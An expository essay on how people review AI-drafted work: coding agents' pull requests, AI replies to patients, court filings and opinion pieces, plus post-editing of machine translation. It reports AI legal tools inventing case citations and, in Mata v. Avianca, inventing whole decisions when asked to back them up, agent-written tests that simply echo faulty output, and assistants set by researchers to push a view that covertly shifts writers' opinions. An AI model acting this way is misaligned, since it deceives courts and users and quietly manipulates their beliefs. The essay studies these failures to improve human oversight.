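A programmer who reviews an AI agent's code can run it, which a translator can't do with a draft. A compiler, which turns code into a form a computer can execute, rejects code that breaks the language's rules. A type checker rejects code that uses the wrong kind of data, such as text where a number belongs. Tests run the program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected answers. These checks take almost no effort to repeat, and they work as well on the thousandth change as on the first.

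A translator can check a translation against a source text that contains everything the translation should say. A programmer may have only a one-line request that leaves out most of the situations the program will have to handle. Someone has to decide what the program should do in those situations before anyone can judge whether the code is correct.

Programmers usually review code in a pull request, a proposed change that colleagues can discuss before someone merges it into the shared code or turns it down. Coding agents such as Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Devin now open pull requests themselves. Google reports that AI produces 75 percent of its new code, according to Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*

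### One wrong number

For an experiment described in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) planted an error in a program that converts ordinary numbers into other bases. To convert a number to hexadecimal, or base 16, the program should call `decimalToAnyBase(num, 16)`. The faulty version has 8 in place of 16, so it converts to octal instead. Automatic checks would treat this error as follows:

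| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Compiler and type checker | Pass, because 8 and 16 are both whole numbers |
| Test that converts 5 | Passes, because 5 is written "5" in both bases |
| Test that converts 255, with the answer worked out from the request | Fails, because the program returns 377 instead of FF |
| Test that converts 255, with the answer copied from the program's output | Passes, because the test expects 377 |

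An agent that writes its own tests could easily produce the last kind. A human reviewer who remembers that hexadecimal means base 16 can catch the error by reading the line, but nothing about the line looks odd. GPT-4 missed the error when Tufano and colleagues asked it for a detailed review.

Passing tests can also mislead people who are already correcting the code. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues, 2023), 30 programmers corrected code from Codex, at the time a model that completed short pieces of code. One function was meant to write numbers in base 7 but added an extra zero to every answer. Deleting the zero made the function pass all the tests provided, but it failed on one unusual input the tests didn't cover. Eight programmers submitted that version.

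Tests and careful reading can't establish what a program should do in cases the request didn't cover. If a request for a program that converts integers to hexadecimal doesn't specify whether it should accept negative numbers, both "-FF" and an error message are defensible outputs for -255. A translator who finds an ambiguous sentence has a similar problem, but an ambiguous sentence is easier to notice than a missing requirement.

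### Following an AI reviewer's comments

Translators who correct a draft tend to stay close to it, and programmers often leave an agent's code unchanged. *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests* (2026) cites a study in which maintainers, the people who run a project, merged 83.8 percent of agent-assisted pull requests and made no further changes to 54.9 percent of those. As with translations, these figures aren't evidence of anchoring without unaided versions to compare them with.

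The best evidence of anchoring concerns review comments. Tufano and colleagues had 29 developers review small programs containing planted problems, from logic errors to misleading documentation. They assigned each developer one program to review unaided, one with a review by GPT-4, and one with a review that listed every planted problem. They told the developers that an AI had also written this last review.

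| | Unaided | With GPT-4's review | With the complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted problems reported | 50% (median) | 50% (median) | Usually 100% |
| All problems reported, on average | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Average time in minutes | 42 | 56 | 57 |

GPT-4's reviews already listed 42 percent of the planted problems on average. If the developers had searched for the rest as well as they did unaided, they would have found half of the remaining 58 percent, for a total of 71 percent. They reported only 50 percent. The calculation is rough, since it mixes averages with medians and assumes that people and GPT-4 don't tend to find the same easy problems.

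The lines developers commented on also suggest anchoring. Developers working unaided commented on 484 different lines of code in total, while those given GPT-4's reviews commented on 371, although the second group reported more problems. Most of the additional problems were minor. The AI reviews saved no time even when they were complete, because developers still had to check each comment against the code.

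So anchoring carries over from translation to code review, at least in where reviewers look. Models have improved greatly since GPT-4, and a newer model would probably list more than 42 percent of the problems. That would raise the total found, but it would also give developers more reason to stop searching on their own.

### Errors in code that looks right

Reviewers miss many accuracy errors in fluent translations, and errors in code can be just as hard to notice. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (2025) found that functional bugs, which make a program do the wrong thing, were one of the two kinds of bugs that earlier studies reported most often.

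Early experiments on the security of AI-assisted code gave mixed results. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) found that people with an AI assistant wrote significantly less secure code and were more likely to believe it was secure. But *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024) describes an experiment by Sandoval and colleagues in which programmers using AI suggestions produced only 10 percent more security bugs than programmers without them. Both experiments used assistants now several generations old, and the participants were writing code rather than reviewing a finished change.

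*Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues, 2026) examined 675 security-related pull requests from AI agents. Projects merged many that had flaws and often rejected others for reasons such as inactivity or missing tests. These records can't show how often human reviewers catch flaws, because some flawed pull requests may have been merged without human review.

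None of these studies gave reviewers equally faulty code from people and from agents and compared how many faults they caught, so whether cleaner-looking code lowers the catch rate is untested. Software tests also complicate the comparison with translation because they remove many of the easy-to-find errors. The remaining errors should be harder to find on average, so the catch rate could fall even if the reviewer is as careful as before.

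### Where programmers look

*How Readable is Model-generated Code?* (Al Madi, 2022), an eye-tracking study, suggests that programmers may pay less attention to AI-written code. Students wrote a Minesweeper game, partly with Copilot and partly with a human partner. The 15 students with usable recordings looked at each piece of code for an average of 585 milliseconds when working with Copilot, against 696 when typing alongside a partner. But working with another person may change how people read, and the code differed between conditions.

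In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) showed 32 software professionals only code that people had written. They labelled some passages as AI-generated and showed the same passages to other participants without the label. Participants looked longer at the labelled code. For one 25-line passage, the label added about 15 seconds, or 60 percent.

Reviewers' eyes still jumped the same distance between fixations, which Khojah and colleagues interpret as equal thoroughness. But the reviewers also looked for longer in total, which could mean that they reread the code more often, and rereading is a kind of thoroughness. The researchers planted faults in the code but didn't count how many each person found, so the study doesn't show whether the extra time helped.

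Post-editors looked less at the source text but as long as before at the translation, so the drop in attention was limited to the source. In Khojah and colleagues' experiment, the closest equivalent to a source was the prompt supposedly given to the AI, which they printed above each labelled passage. Fourteen participants said they had used it. Seven of them checked the code against it as a requirement, including two who also used it as documentation, and the other seven used it only to help them understand the code. So reviewers don't always look less at AI-written code, but most may still make little use of the prompt when they have it.

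### Marking uncertain code

Vasconcelos and colleagues also tested whether marking doubtful code helps. Each programmer corrected one program without marks, one with marks on words that Codex had given a low probability, and one with marks on words that at least four of six earlier programmers had changed.

Marks based on Codex's probabilities gave no benefit. They often fell on correct code, such as a new variable name. With marks based on earlier edits, programmers finished in 8.6 minutes on average, compared with 9.3 without marks and 9.6 with the probability marks. Their code also passed more tests (50 percent, compared with 38 and 30), but that difference could be due to chance. Many programmers ran out of the ten minutes allowed, which makes both results harder to interpret.

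The edit-based marks didn't make programmers neglect the rest of the code, though the paper's main comparison could suggest otherwise. With the marks, they left 87.1 percent of unmarked words unchanged. Without the marks, they left 79.3 percent of all words unchanged, or about 87 percent excluding the faulty words that the marks would have covered.

Marking possible errors has had mixed results in code, as it has in translation. The useful marks relied on corrections six people had already made to the same program, which a real reviewer wouldn't have. Compilers and failing tests also mark errors, with far fewer false alarms, so marks from a model are worth adding only if they show errors those checks miss.

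### Time spent reviewing

The best-known measurements of how AI affects programmers' speed cover whole tasks. In a trial run from February to June 2025 by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, experienced programmers took 19 percent longer on tasks when they could use AI. In a follow-up that began in August 2025, ten of the original programmers took 18 percent less time with AI, and 47 new recruits took 4 percent less, but both uncertainty ranges include no change (METR, 2026).

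METR thinks the true saving was larger. Between 30 and 50 percent of the programmers said they had kept some tasks out of the experiment because they didn't want to do them without AI. Programmers who worked on something else while an agent ran also had trouble reporting their time. The figures don't separate time spent reviewing from time spent writing.

Pull request records show how long changes wait, but not how long anyone spends reading them. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) reports that, in a selected sample, 57.7 percent of the agents' merged pull requests were merged within six minutes of opening. Those that received a review or comment took a median of 2.2 hours. Software carried out some of the merges, so a quick merge was not necessarily a careless human decision.

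People may need more discussion to review AI-written code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which reviewers went through 11.8 percent more rounds with AI-written code than with human-written code.

### How many changes a person reviews

Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found no recorded review for 61.4 percent of 33,596 pull requests from agents. AI systems were the only reviewers of another 22.7 percent, which leaves about 16 percent with any human review. That sounds like wholesale neglect, but people's own pull requests often go unreviewed too. Within projects that had both kinds, the figures were much closer:

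| | Agents' pull requests | People's pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| No recorded review | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| AI reviewers only | 41.0% | 34.7% |
| At least one human reviewer | 30.1% | 30.8% |

Human reviewers were about as likely to look at an agent's change as at a colleague's, but they commented differently. About a quarter of their comments on agents' changes were instructions to an AI system, such as telling it to fix a failed check, compared with under 2 percent of those on people's changes.

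*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports a larger gap in another sample, where 50.2 percent of agents' pull requests and 37.9 percent of people's received no review comments. It also points out that what these figures mean depends on who counts as the author. A programmer who asks an agent for a change and then approves it is doing an independent review if the agent is the author, but a self-review if the agent is only a tool. ISO's standards similarly leave open whether post-editing counts as a second person's check.

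*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) estimates that agents' pull requests had a 64 to 68 percent chance of being merged, depending on the stage of the project, while projects merged about 85 percent of people's. If automation bias were the main influence on these decisions, maintainers would probably merge agents' pull requests more often than people's.

### Approval as reviewers gain experience

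Reviewers may still become less demanding as they get used to an agent. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from agents over about seven months. Between the first and last tenth of each person's reviews, the share that ended in approval rose from 27.9 to 42.4 percent, and the average number of comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79. Approval of pull requests written by people in the same projects fell over the period.

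Yu and colleagues think habit is the most likely explanation, because reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to write fewer comments. But a reviewer who finds fewer faults has less to comment on, however carefully they read. The agents received updates during those months, and the researchers had no measure of the code's quality. The median time before a review also rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, probably because changes waited longer in the queue.

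As with cleaner translations, planted errors could help show whether reviewers had fewer faults to find or had become less willing to report them.

### Defects after merging

Software projects record every later change, so researchers can check whether code needed fixing after it was merged, whereas translation researchers rarely learn what effect an error has after publication. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) found that 3.7 percent of AI agents' merged changes needed a confirmed fix within 30 days, compared with 2.3 percent of people's. Within the same projects, the odds of a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' changes as for people's (confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39).

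The comparison may overstate the agents' performance, because in the study of merge rates they worked most often on documentation, software dependencies and tests. Counting fixes also misses problems that nobody noticed. An agent that corrects its own work could therefore look worse than one whose errors stay hidden, and agents made about 70 percent of the fixes to their own changes.

Xia and Miller followed code in 182 projects from May 2025 to May 2026. Later changes replaced or removed AI agents' code about as often as people's, but the rate of corrective changes, such as bug fixes, was 46 percent higher for agents' code. The maintenance burden of agents' code was also about 6 percent higher for every additional ten percentage points of changes that a project merged without review. Projects that skip review may have other weak practices, so this doesn't show that more review would remove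 the difference.

The finding about corrective changes is less secure than it looks. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) reran five published study designs on one collection of code and could change each result by altering a single choice. Xia and Miller's result depended on how software identified which later changes were fixes. When each line counted as independent evidence, 15 of 22 analyses found that Devin's code was changed sooner than human code. That number fell to three when the analyses allowed for lines in the same project tending to change together.

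Different measures can reverse the ranking of agents. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) found that projects undid Codex's changes about half as often as changes written by people, and Devin's about 1.3 times as often. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that Codex's changes needed a fix more often than Devin's (5.5 percent versus 3.7 percent). A team that judges agents by only one of these measures could choose the wrong agent.

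Most of these studies, apart from Xia and Miller's, use pull requests from July 2025 or earlier. Agents have improved a great deal since then, so the error rates they report are probably out of date, but error rates are still hard to measure.

### What a team can do

Splitting AI-written code into small changes is sensible because a reviewer can compare a small change with its request and undo it without losing everything else. The evidence for splitting is indirect, since no study here tested whether it raises the share of problems that reviewers catch. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026) reports that differences between agents in the number of code-quality problems largely disappeared after adjusting for the size of their changes. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that a change with ten times as many commits (the saved steps in a pull request) had 6.1 times the odds of needing a fix, so ten small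 changes could need more fixes in total than one large one.

A team should write down what a change must do before the agent starts, including how it should handle awkward inputs such as zero, negative numbers and missing data. This gives the reviewer something closer to the source text a translator has. Attaching the request to the finished code takes almost no effort, but Khojah and colleagues' results suggest that reviewers also need to be told to check the code against it.

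Someone who hasn't seen the code should write the most important tests from that description. A second AI system could do this more cheaply, but it might misread the request in the same way as the first. For a bug fix, the team should also run the new test on the old code, where it should fail. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) found that tests merged with agents' performance fixes mostly passed on the unfixed code. Such tests can still confirm that the program gives the right answers, but they don't show that it has become faster.

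If the team uses an AI reviewer, the human should finish a first review before seeing its comments, as Tufano and colleagues recommend. They didn't test this approach, and it would take extra time, but it should at least keep the AI's comments from determining where the person looks first.

Planting defects is the most direct way to test whether human review works. *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026) describes a method for testing AI agents that would also suit people. It used 30 realistic pull requests, 25 with defects and five without. The defects included a renamed function that other parts of the program still called by its old name, and code that broke a project's own rules. A script confirmed that each defect was present in the changed code and absent from the original. The five clean pull requests show how often reviewers object to acceptable code.

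A team that reviews 200 changes a month could plant a defect in one of every 20, or 120 a year. If reviewers caught 90, the catch rate would be 75 percent, with a 95 percent interval from about 67 to 82 percent. The planted changes need a block so that nobody merges them by accident. They should also have passed the usual automatic checks, since a defect that the compiler would reject doesn't test the reviewer.

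## Reviewing AI-drafted messages, filings and articles

A reviewer has to check a letter or a legal brief by comparing it with something else, because nobody can run it to see whether it works, as a programmer can with code. A doctor can compare an AI-drafted reply with the patient's message and medical record, and a lawyer can look up the cases that a draft brief cites. Someone who writes an opinion piece with an AI assistant can check the facts in the piece, but no other text determines what the opinion should be.

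A translator's source text is a more complete standard than a medical record or a set of cited cases:

| Document | What the reviewer can check it against | What that check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | The source text | Faults in the source itself |
| Reply to a patient | The patient's message and record | Outdated advice, or a diagnosis nobody has made yet |
| Court filing | The cited cases | Relevant cases that the draft doesn't cite |
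| Opinion piece | Records of the facts it mentions | A view the writer would not otherwise have expressed |

### Replies to patients

Many patients can write to their doctors through a website called a patient portal, and more than 100 health systems use generative AI to help staff answer. The doctor receives a draft and can edit it, send it unchanged or write a different reply.

In 2025, Biro and colleagues published an experiment on how well doctors review these drafts. As Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes it, 20 primary care physicians in the Baltimore–Washington area reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to fictitious patients. Four drafts contained serious errors. One misspelled the name of a medicine, another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, and a third overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth gave general advice about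 stomach viruses for a child with symptoms of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages?* reports that 20 physicians reviewing AI-drafted replies missed 66.6 percent of the faulty drafts on average. At least 13 of the 20 missed each error, and between 35 and 45 percent sent the faulty drafts unedited. Only one physician corrected all four errors.

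At most nine physicians sent any one faulty draft unedited, so at least four must have edited each draft and left the error in place. Here too, how much someone edits is a poor sign of how carefully they have checked.

Only five physicians noticed the problem with the child. A doctor could have confirmed everything the draft said about stomach viruses and still missed the problem, because the error was an omission. To find it, the doctor had to read the patient's message and work out the likely diagnosis, just as they would have without a draft.

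Ninety percent of the physicians said they trusted the AI's performance, and 75 percent believed the drafts were safe to use. Since 19 of the 20 sent at least one reply with an error, at least 14 must have done so while believing the drafts were safe.

Biro and colleagues suggest that the physicians became less watchful because most of the drafts were sound. That probably explains only part of the result, because four of the 18 drafts (22 percent) were faulty, a far larger share than in most experiments on rare targets. If rarity does lower vigilance, physicians may do worse with a real inbox in which faulty drafts are less common.

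The experiment has two larger weaknesses. Every physician worked from drafts, so the results can't show how many would have missed the blood clot or the ketoacidosis when replying unaided. The patients were also fictional, and doctors may take more care with real ones.

### Drafts in working clinics

Records from working clinics, by contrast, show that clinicians often ignore the drafts. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) followed 75 healthcare professionals at a New York health system from October 2023 to August 2024. Overall use of the drafts was low, at 19.4 percent, although it rose from 12 to 20 percent after the health system improved its instructions to the model. The software also drafted a reply to every message, including the 80 percent that nobody answered, which gave staff more text to look at.

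Low use of the drafts is consistent with the simulation, because clinicians may reject drafts that are obviously unsuitable and still overlook errors in the ones they accept. *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (2026) describes two risks of a poor draft. It can take so long to edit that it saves no time, or a clinician can send it unedited.

A Dartmouth-led team analysed more than 146,000 primary care conversations and found that AI drafts often missed the clinical context. Sarah Preum, one of the researchers, told Patient Care Online that "AI can sound like a doctor but not think like one" (*AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies May Increase Primary Care Clinician Editing Burden*, 2026). Neural translation posed a similar problem when its fluency improved more than its accuracy. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses to patient messages* summarises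 an experiment by Kaur and colleagues in which health professionals rated GPT-3.5's replies as more readable and more empathetic than real doctors' replies. There was no significant difference in accuracy. A reviewer therefore has no reason to think that a reply contains better medical advice because it is kind and clear.

AI drafting appears to save little time on patient portal messages. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports New York University data in which drafts cut about 20 seconds from each response, though reviewing and editing could offset that saving. By comparison, machine translation post-editors at Autodesk and TranslateMedia saved about 40 percent of their time.

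Such a small saving justifies very little extra risk under the earlier formula. Saving 20 seconds per reply adds up to about five and a half hours over 1,000 replies. If doctors who work from drafts send one more dangerous reply per thousand than they would have written themselves, the drafts are worth having only if that reply does less harm than five and a half hours of a doctor's time is worth. Drafts might also prevent errors that doctors would make alone, and nobody knows which effect is larger without a comparison to doctors writing unaided.

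### A court filing from draft to sanction

In law, the best-known AI error is a citation of a case that doesn't exist. A 2025 sanctions order from the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, in the insurance dispute *Lacey v. State Farm*, describes how one set of errors got into a brief. Two law firms represented the plaintiff. A lawyer at one firm used AI tools to produce an outline for the brief and sent it to the other firm. The lawyers there didn't know that AI had produced the outline and didn't ask. They incorporated it into the brief, and nobody at either firm checked the citations.

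The brief went to Michael Wilner, a retired judge whom the court had appointed to handle disputes over evidence. He began looking up the cases it cited and couldn't confirm two of them, so he emailed the lawyers. Later that day they sent a new version without those two citations, and an associate thanked him for catching the errors. The new version still contained about half a dozen other errors. Wilner eventually found that roughly nine of the 27 citations in the original ten-page brief were wrong in some way.

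The lawyers had treated the two errors he reported as a complete list. But he had looked up only some of the citations, much as a company might check a sample of a translation, and two errors in a sample are a reason to check the rest.

Wilner wrote that the invented authorities had persuaded him, or at least interested him, and had almost ended up in a judicial order. He disregarded the briefs, refused the plaintiff's requests for evidence and ordered the firms to pay $31,100. At ten minutes each, checking all 27 citations would have taken four and a half hours.

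Other lawyers have repeated the mistake of correcting only part of a filing. Masnick reports in *ai hallucinations* that lawyers for the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, an American campaign group, filed a corrected brief in 2026 that contained more fake cases. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 case that made the problem famous, opposing lawyers and the court questioned the citations. Charlotin records in *AI Hallucination Cases* that the lawyers who had filed them responded with copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also invented. A reviewer has to check a citation against a court record or legal database, because asking the same system again may produce a more detailed fake.

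Written rules and a second check don't always prevent these errors either. The Wall Street firm Sullivan & Cromwell requires its lawyers to verify every AI-generated citation independently, but in April 2026 it apologised to a bankruptcy judge for a motion with invented and misquoted authorities. *Sullivan & Cromwell apologizes to US bankruptcy judge for AI‑generated errors* (Wilbur, 2026) reports that its lawyers hadn't followed the rule and that the firm's ordinary citation check had also missed the errors. The opposing firm found them. Unlike most second reviewers inside a firm, opposing lawyers check the document separately and benefit from every error they find.

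### Checking that a case supports the claim

A cited case can exist without supporting the argument. The *Lacey* brief quoted a passage that strongly supported the plaintiff's position and attributed it to *National Steel Products*, a real 1985 decision that doesn't contain the passage. A reviewer who only confirmed that the case existed would have approved the citation.

Removing a false quotation may leave a false claim behind. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware lawyer who deleted invented quotation marks from a brief but kept the false statements of law. The reviewer therefore has to find the passage in the cited decision that supports each claim, which requires legal knowledge as well as access to it.

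Even this won't reveal a case that the draft should have cited. To find one, a lawyer would have to research the law again without relying on the draft. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) lists arguments that quietly hurt the client among AI's legal mistakes. A brief can make such an argument even when all its citations are correct.

### Why case counts give no error rate

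Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, maintains a worldwide database of court decisions about material that AI invented. It grew from 1,455 cases in mid-May to 2,334 on 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*).

Calculating an error rate would also require the number of filings drafted with AI, which nobody knows. The database mostly covers cases in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, so it omits errors that no one noticed and those that lawyers corrected before filing. When the database listed 719 cases, Social Science Space called them a tiny fraction of American litigation but noted that courts may have missed others. Charlotin doesn't think there are many cases, all things considered.

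The count is also weak evidence about professionals, because most of the cases involve people who represent themselves. In *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, Lee (2026) provisionally classifies 64 of 100 entries as involving self-represented people and 18 as involving lawyers. Lee warns that these figures don't establish who makes more errors. Some entries are only suspected uses of AI, and lawyers may file far more or far fewer AI-assisted documents than other people do.

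Charlotin's quarterly case counts fell during 2026, from 462 to 435 and then 376, with 117 so far in the fourth quarter. He attributes the fall largely to better models and tools, but some of it may come from delays in finding cases. The total grew by 879 between 17 May and 23 November. If the second quarter's cases were spread evenly, only about 700 of those cases date from after 17 May, and the rest would be older cases that he found late. The counts for the latest quarters will probably grow in the same way.

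UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues that found hallucination rates of 17 to 33 percent in AI legal research tools, before any human review. Newer tools may hallucinate less. To find out what share of these errors lawyers catch, a firm would have to plant some in drafts, as Biro and colleagues in effect did in their experiment with doctors.

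### Writing with an opinionated assistant

An invented case in a legal filing is an error no matter who cites it, but a sentence in an opinion piece can be defensible and still express a view that the writer took from the AI draft.

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote unaided. The others had an assistant based on GPT-3 that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. They did not know that the researchers had instructed the assistant to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad.

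Judges who rated each sentence found that people with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as the unaided group to argue that social media is good. The critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. In a survey afterwards, 45 percent of those who used the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35 percent of the unaided group.

Laziness explains only part of this. Participants wrote 63 percent of their sentences without accepting any suggested text, and the effect on the posts was still about half as large among people who took four to six minutes as among those who took less than 160 seconds. Only 10 percent of participants recognised that the suggestions were unbalanced when the suggestions supported their own view, compared with 30 percent when the suggestions opposed it.

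Later experiments with models newer than GPT-3 had similar results. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two by Williams-Ceci and colleagues. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing. On a five-point scale, those with a biased assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position than those who wrote unaided. Even the roughly 30 percent who accepted none of its suggestions moved towards its position.

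In the second experiment, 1,097 people gave their opinions weeks before writing about subjects such as the death penalty. The views of those who wrote with the assistant, which used GPT-4, moved towards those in its output, while the views of the unaided group did not change. Warning people about the bias beforehand or telling them about it afterwards made no difference.

The first experiment also had a group that read the same arguments in a list before writing, and the list had a weaker effect than the suggestions. Something about writing alongside the assistant must have added to the influence, so the effect was more than writers being persuaded by good arguments, which would be legitimate.

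In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) replayed writing sessions to 19 participants and asked what they had been thinking. The writers often turned to an AI suggestion before they had finished forming their own idea, then built on it. They felt in control because they could edit anything. In records of 1,291 sessions, people who saw suggestions on a topic were more likely to write about it, even after the researchers accounted for suggested text that participants had accepted directly.

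These experiments used deliberately biased assistants, so the results don't show how much an ordinary assistant shifts its users' views. They also measured opinions only over the short term. Several researchers worked on all three studies, so a replication by another group would be valuable.

This is anchoring, as when a draft affects how a translator reads a sentence, but it is harder to correct. A translator can go back to the unchanged source, while a writer can only check the draft against their own opinion, which can change as they write. An editor who read one of the posts would find nothing to correct. Jakesch and colleagues could detect the influence only by comparing hundreds of posts from people they had randomly assigned to different assistants.

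Warnings may work better when people can check the answer. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* reports that warnings reduced how much people adopted a system's bias. It builds on an experiment in which people sorted images in a simulated medical diagnosis. The images had clear classification criteria, so participants could see when the AI was wrong, which isn't possible with an opinion on the death penalty.

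### Adapting translators' checks

For patient messages, the most useful practice to borrow from translation is reading the source first. A doctor would read the message and the relevant part of the record, decide what the reply must include, and only then open the draft. Studies of translation haven't shown that this order catches more errors, but the case for it is stronger here because two of the four errors in Biro and colleagues' drafts were missed warning signs. Reading the source first would take up some of the 20 seconds that a draft saves, so a clinic could limit drafts to routine matters such as appointments and have doctors answer messages about new symptoms themselves.

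A clinic can also plant errors in drafts to measure how often its doctors catch them, with a software block to keep the faulty replies from reaching patients. Some of the planted errors should be omissions, because a test with only wrong doses and names would not measure whether doctors notice missing information.

Checklists suit court filings better than they suit translations, because each citation is a separate item that someone can look up. Software can confirm that a case exists. A lawyer then has to find the quotation and note the passage that supports the claim. If one citation fails, the lawyer has to check all of them again. Whoever passes on an AI-generated outline should label it, since the second firm in *Lacey* might have checked the citations if it had known where they came from. To find cases the draft omits, a second lawyer could research the legal question without seeing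 the brief.

Before using the assistant, the writer of an opinion piece can write down a position and the main reasons for it. This is the nearest equivalent to translating a sentence before seeing the draft. The writer can then compare the finished article with these notes and ask what, if anything, changed their mind. None of these experiments tested this, and a writer whose view has shifted may simply prefer the new one, but an editor could still compare the article with the notes.

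## Reviewing AI systems more capable than the reviewer

The doctors and lawyers in the previous section could have written the drafts they were checking, but reviewers can no longer always assume that they could. Machine translation now rivals professional work on some texts, so it is a good test of whether review still helps when the draft is as good as what the reviewer would have written.

### Post-editing the strongest drafts

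The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) holds an annual competition in which people score machine translations alongside human ones. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) examines nine contests in which experts marked the errors. The human translation came first in five of the six contests in 2022 and 2023, but in none of the three in 2024, when between 19 and 42 percent of the human-translated passages contained at least one error.

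WMT's broader rankings, which group translations whose scores are too close to separate, are less one-sided. *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Avramidis et al., 2024) put the human translation in the top group for 7 of 11 language pairs. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova et al., 2025), which used texts chosen to be harder, did so for only 6 of 15.

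*In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) recalculated the 2026 results from the raters' published scores. Human translations written from scratch again ranked first, out of 44 entries. Machine translations that people had post-edited ranked eighth, behind six AI systems, when every passage counted equally, and second when every document counted equally. These ranks are only a rough guide because the raters scored different entries on different texts.

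Kanojia and colleagues also made a fairer comparison between their own entry and each kind of human work, using identical texts. Their entry consisted of translations that software had selected from the output of seven AI models.

| | Human translation from scratch | Human post-editing |
|---|---|---|
| Lead over the automatic entry, by passage (points out of 100) | 5.7 | 5.8 |
| The same lead, leaving out speech | 3.6 | 2.2 |
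| Marked errors per passage | 1.22 | 0.81 |
| Major errors per passage | 0.30 | 0.36 |

Post-edited translations and human translations from scratch beat the automatic entry by about the same margin. The post-edited texts had a third fewer marked errors than the translations from scratch but slightly more major ones. Insertion markers, which presumably show where words are missing, made up about 20 percent of the marks on post-edited texts and 8 percent of those on translations from scratch. That would fit the earlier finding that omissions are hard for a reviewer to see.

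Much of the human lead came from videos, which speech-recognition software had transcribed. The raters judged each translation against the video itself, so anyone who watched it could correct mistakes that were not apparent from the transcript. The automatic entry was also unusually weak on these texts because the selection software often chose a poor translation.

None of these rankings compares a post-edited text with the draft it started from. The best evidence on that still comes from Liu and colleagues, whose post-editors reduced the penalty points in the best drafts of 2023 by 10 percent in German and 16 percent in English. A much smaller Slovak check in *skLEP* (2025) found that post-editing improved nearly every text that the annotators thought needed it, though one editor accidentally repeated a word. A native speaker had picked out 30 texts as needing editing, but the annotators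 agreed on only 14 of them.

Dhaipule and colleagues report that older post-edits are typically worse than a newer model's own output, so they provide little evidence about today's drafts. In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026), machine translations were more accurate than the human reference but less fluent. If that holds more widely, a post-editor may now improve a strong draft's style more than its accuracy, though most clients pay a bilingual reviewer mainly for accuracy.

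In *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026), human raters put human translation from scratch first, but a language model gave it an average rank of only 13.3. The model gave human post-editing the best average rank of any entry, 1.3. A company choosing between the two methods would therefore have made a different choice if it had relied on the model instead of the human raters. The paper suggests that the model may favour polished text, or may penalise the freer choices of someone translating from scratch. The human raters' preference for translation from scratch makes the second explanation more likely.

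Needless changes matter more as drafts improve. The developers of the AIDA Agents system report, in the European Association for Machine Translation's *Proceedings of the 26th Annual Conference*, that 70 to 98 percent of its segments were ready to publish without post-editing. Suppose two of a text's 100 segments are faulty. A reviewer who corrects 75 percent of errors removes 1.5 on average. In the earlier studies of over-editing, at least a quarter of the changes to correct text introduced an error. At that rate, six needless changes would add at least 1.5 errors on average and cancel the benefit of the review. If 30 segments were faulty, the reviewer would remove 22.5 errors on average, and the same six changes would hardly matter.

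### When a person and an AI do better together

Researchers have asked the same question in many other fields. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. People working with AI usually did better than people working alone, but on average they did 0.23 standard deviations worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better.

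The average combines two opposite results. When people alone were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 standard deviations. People who are better at the task than the AI can tell which of its answers to reject, but less capable reviewers will often reject correct ones.

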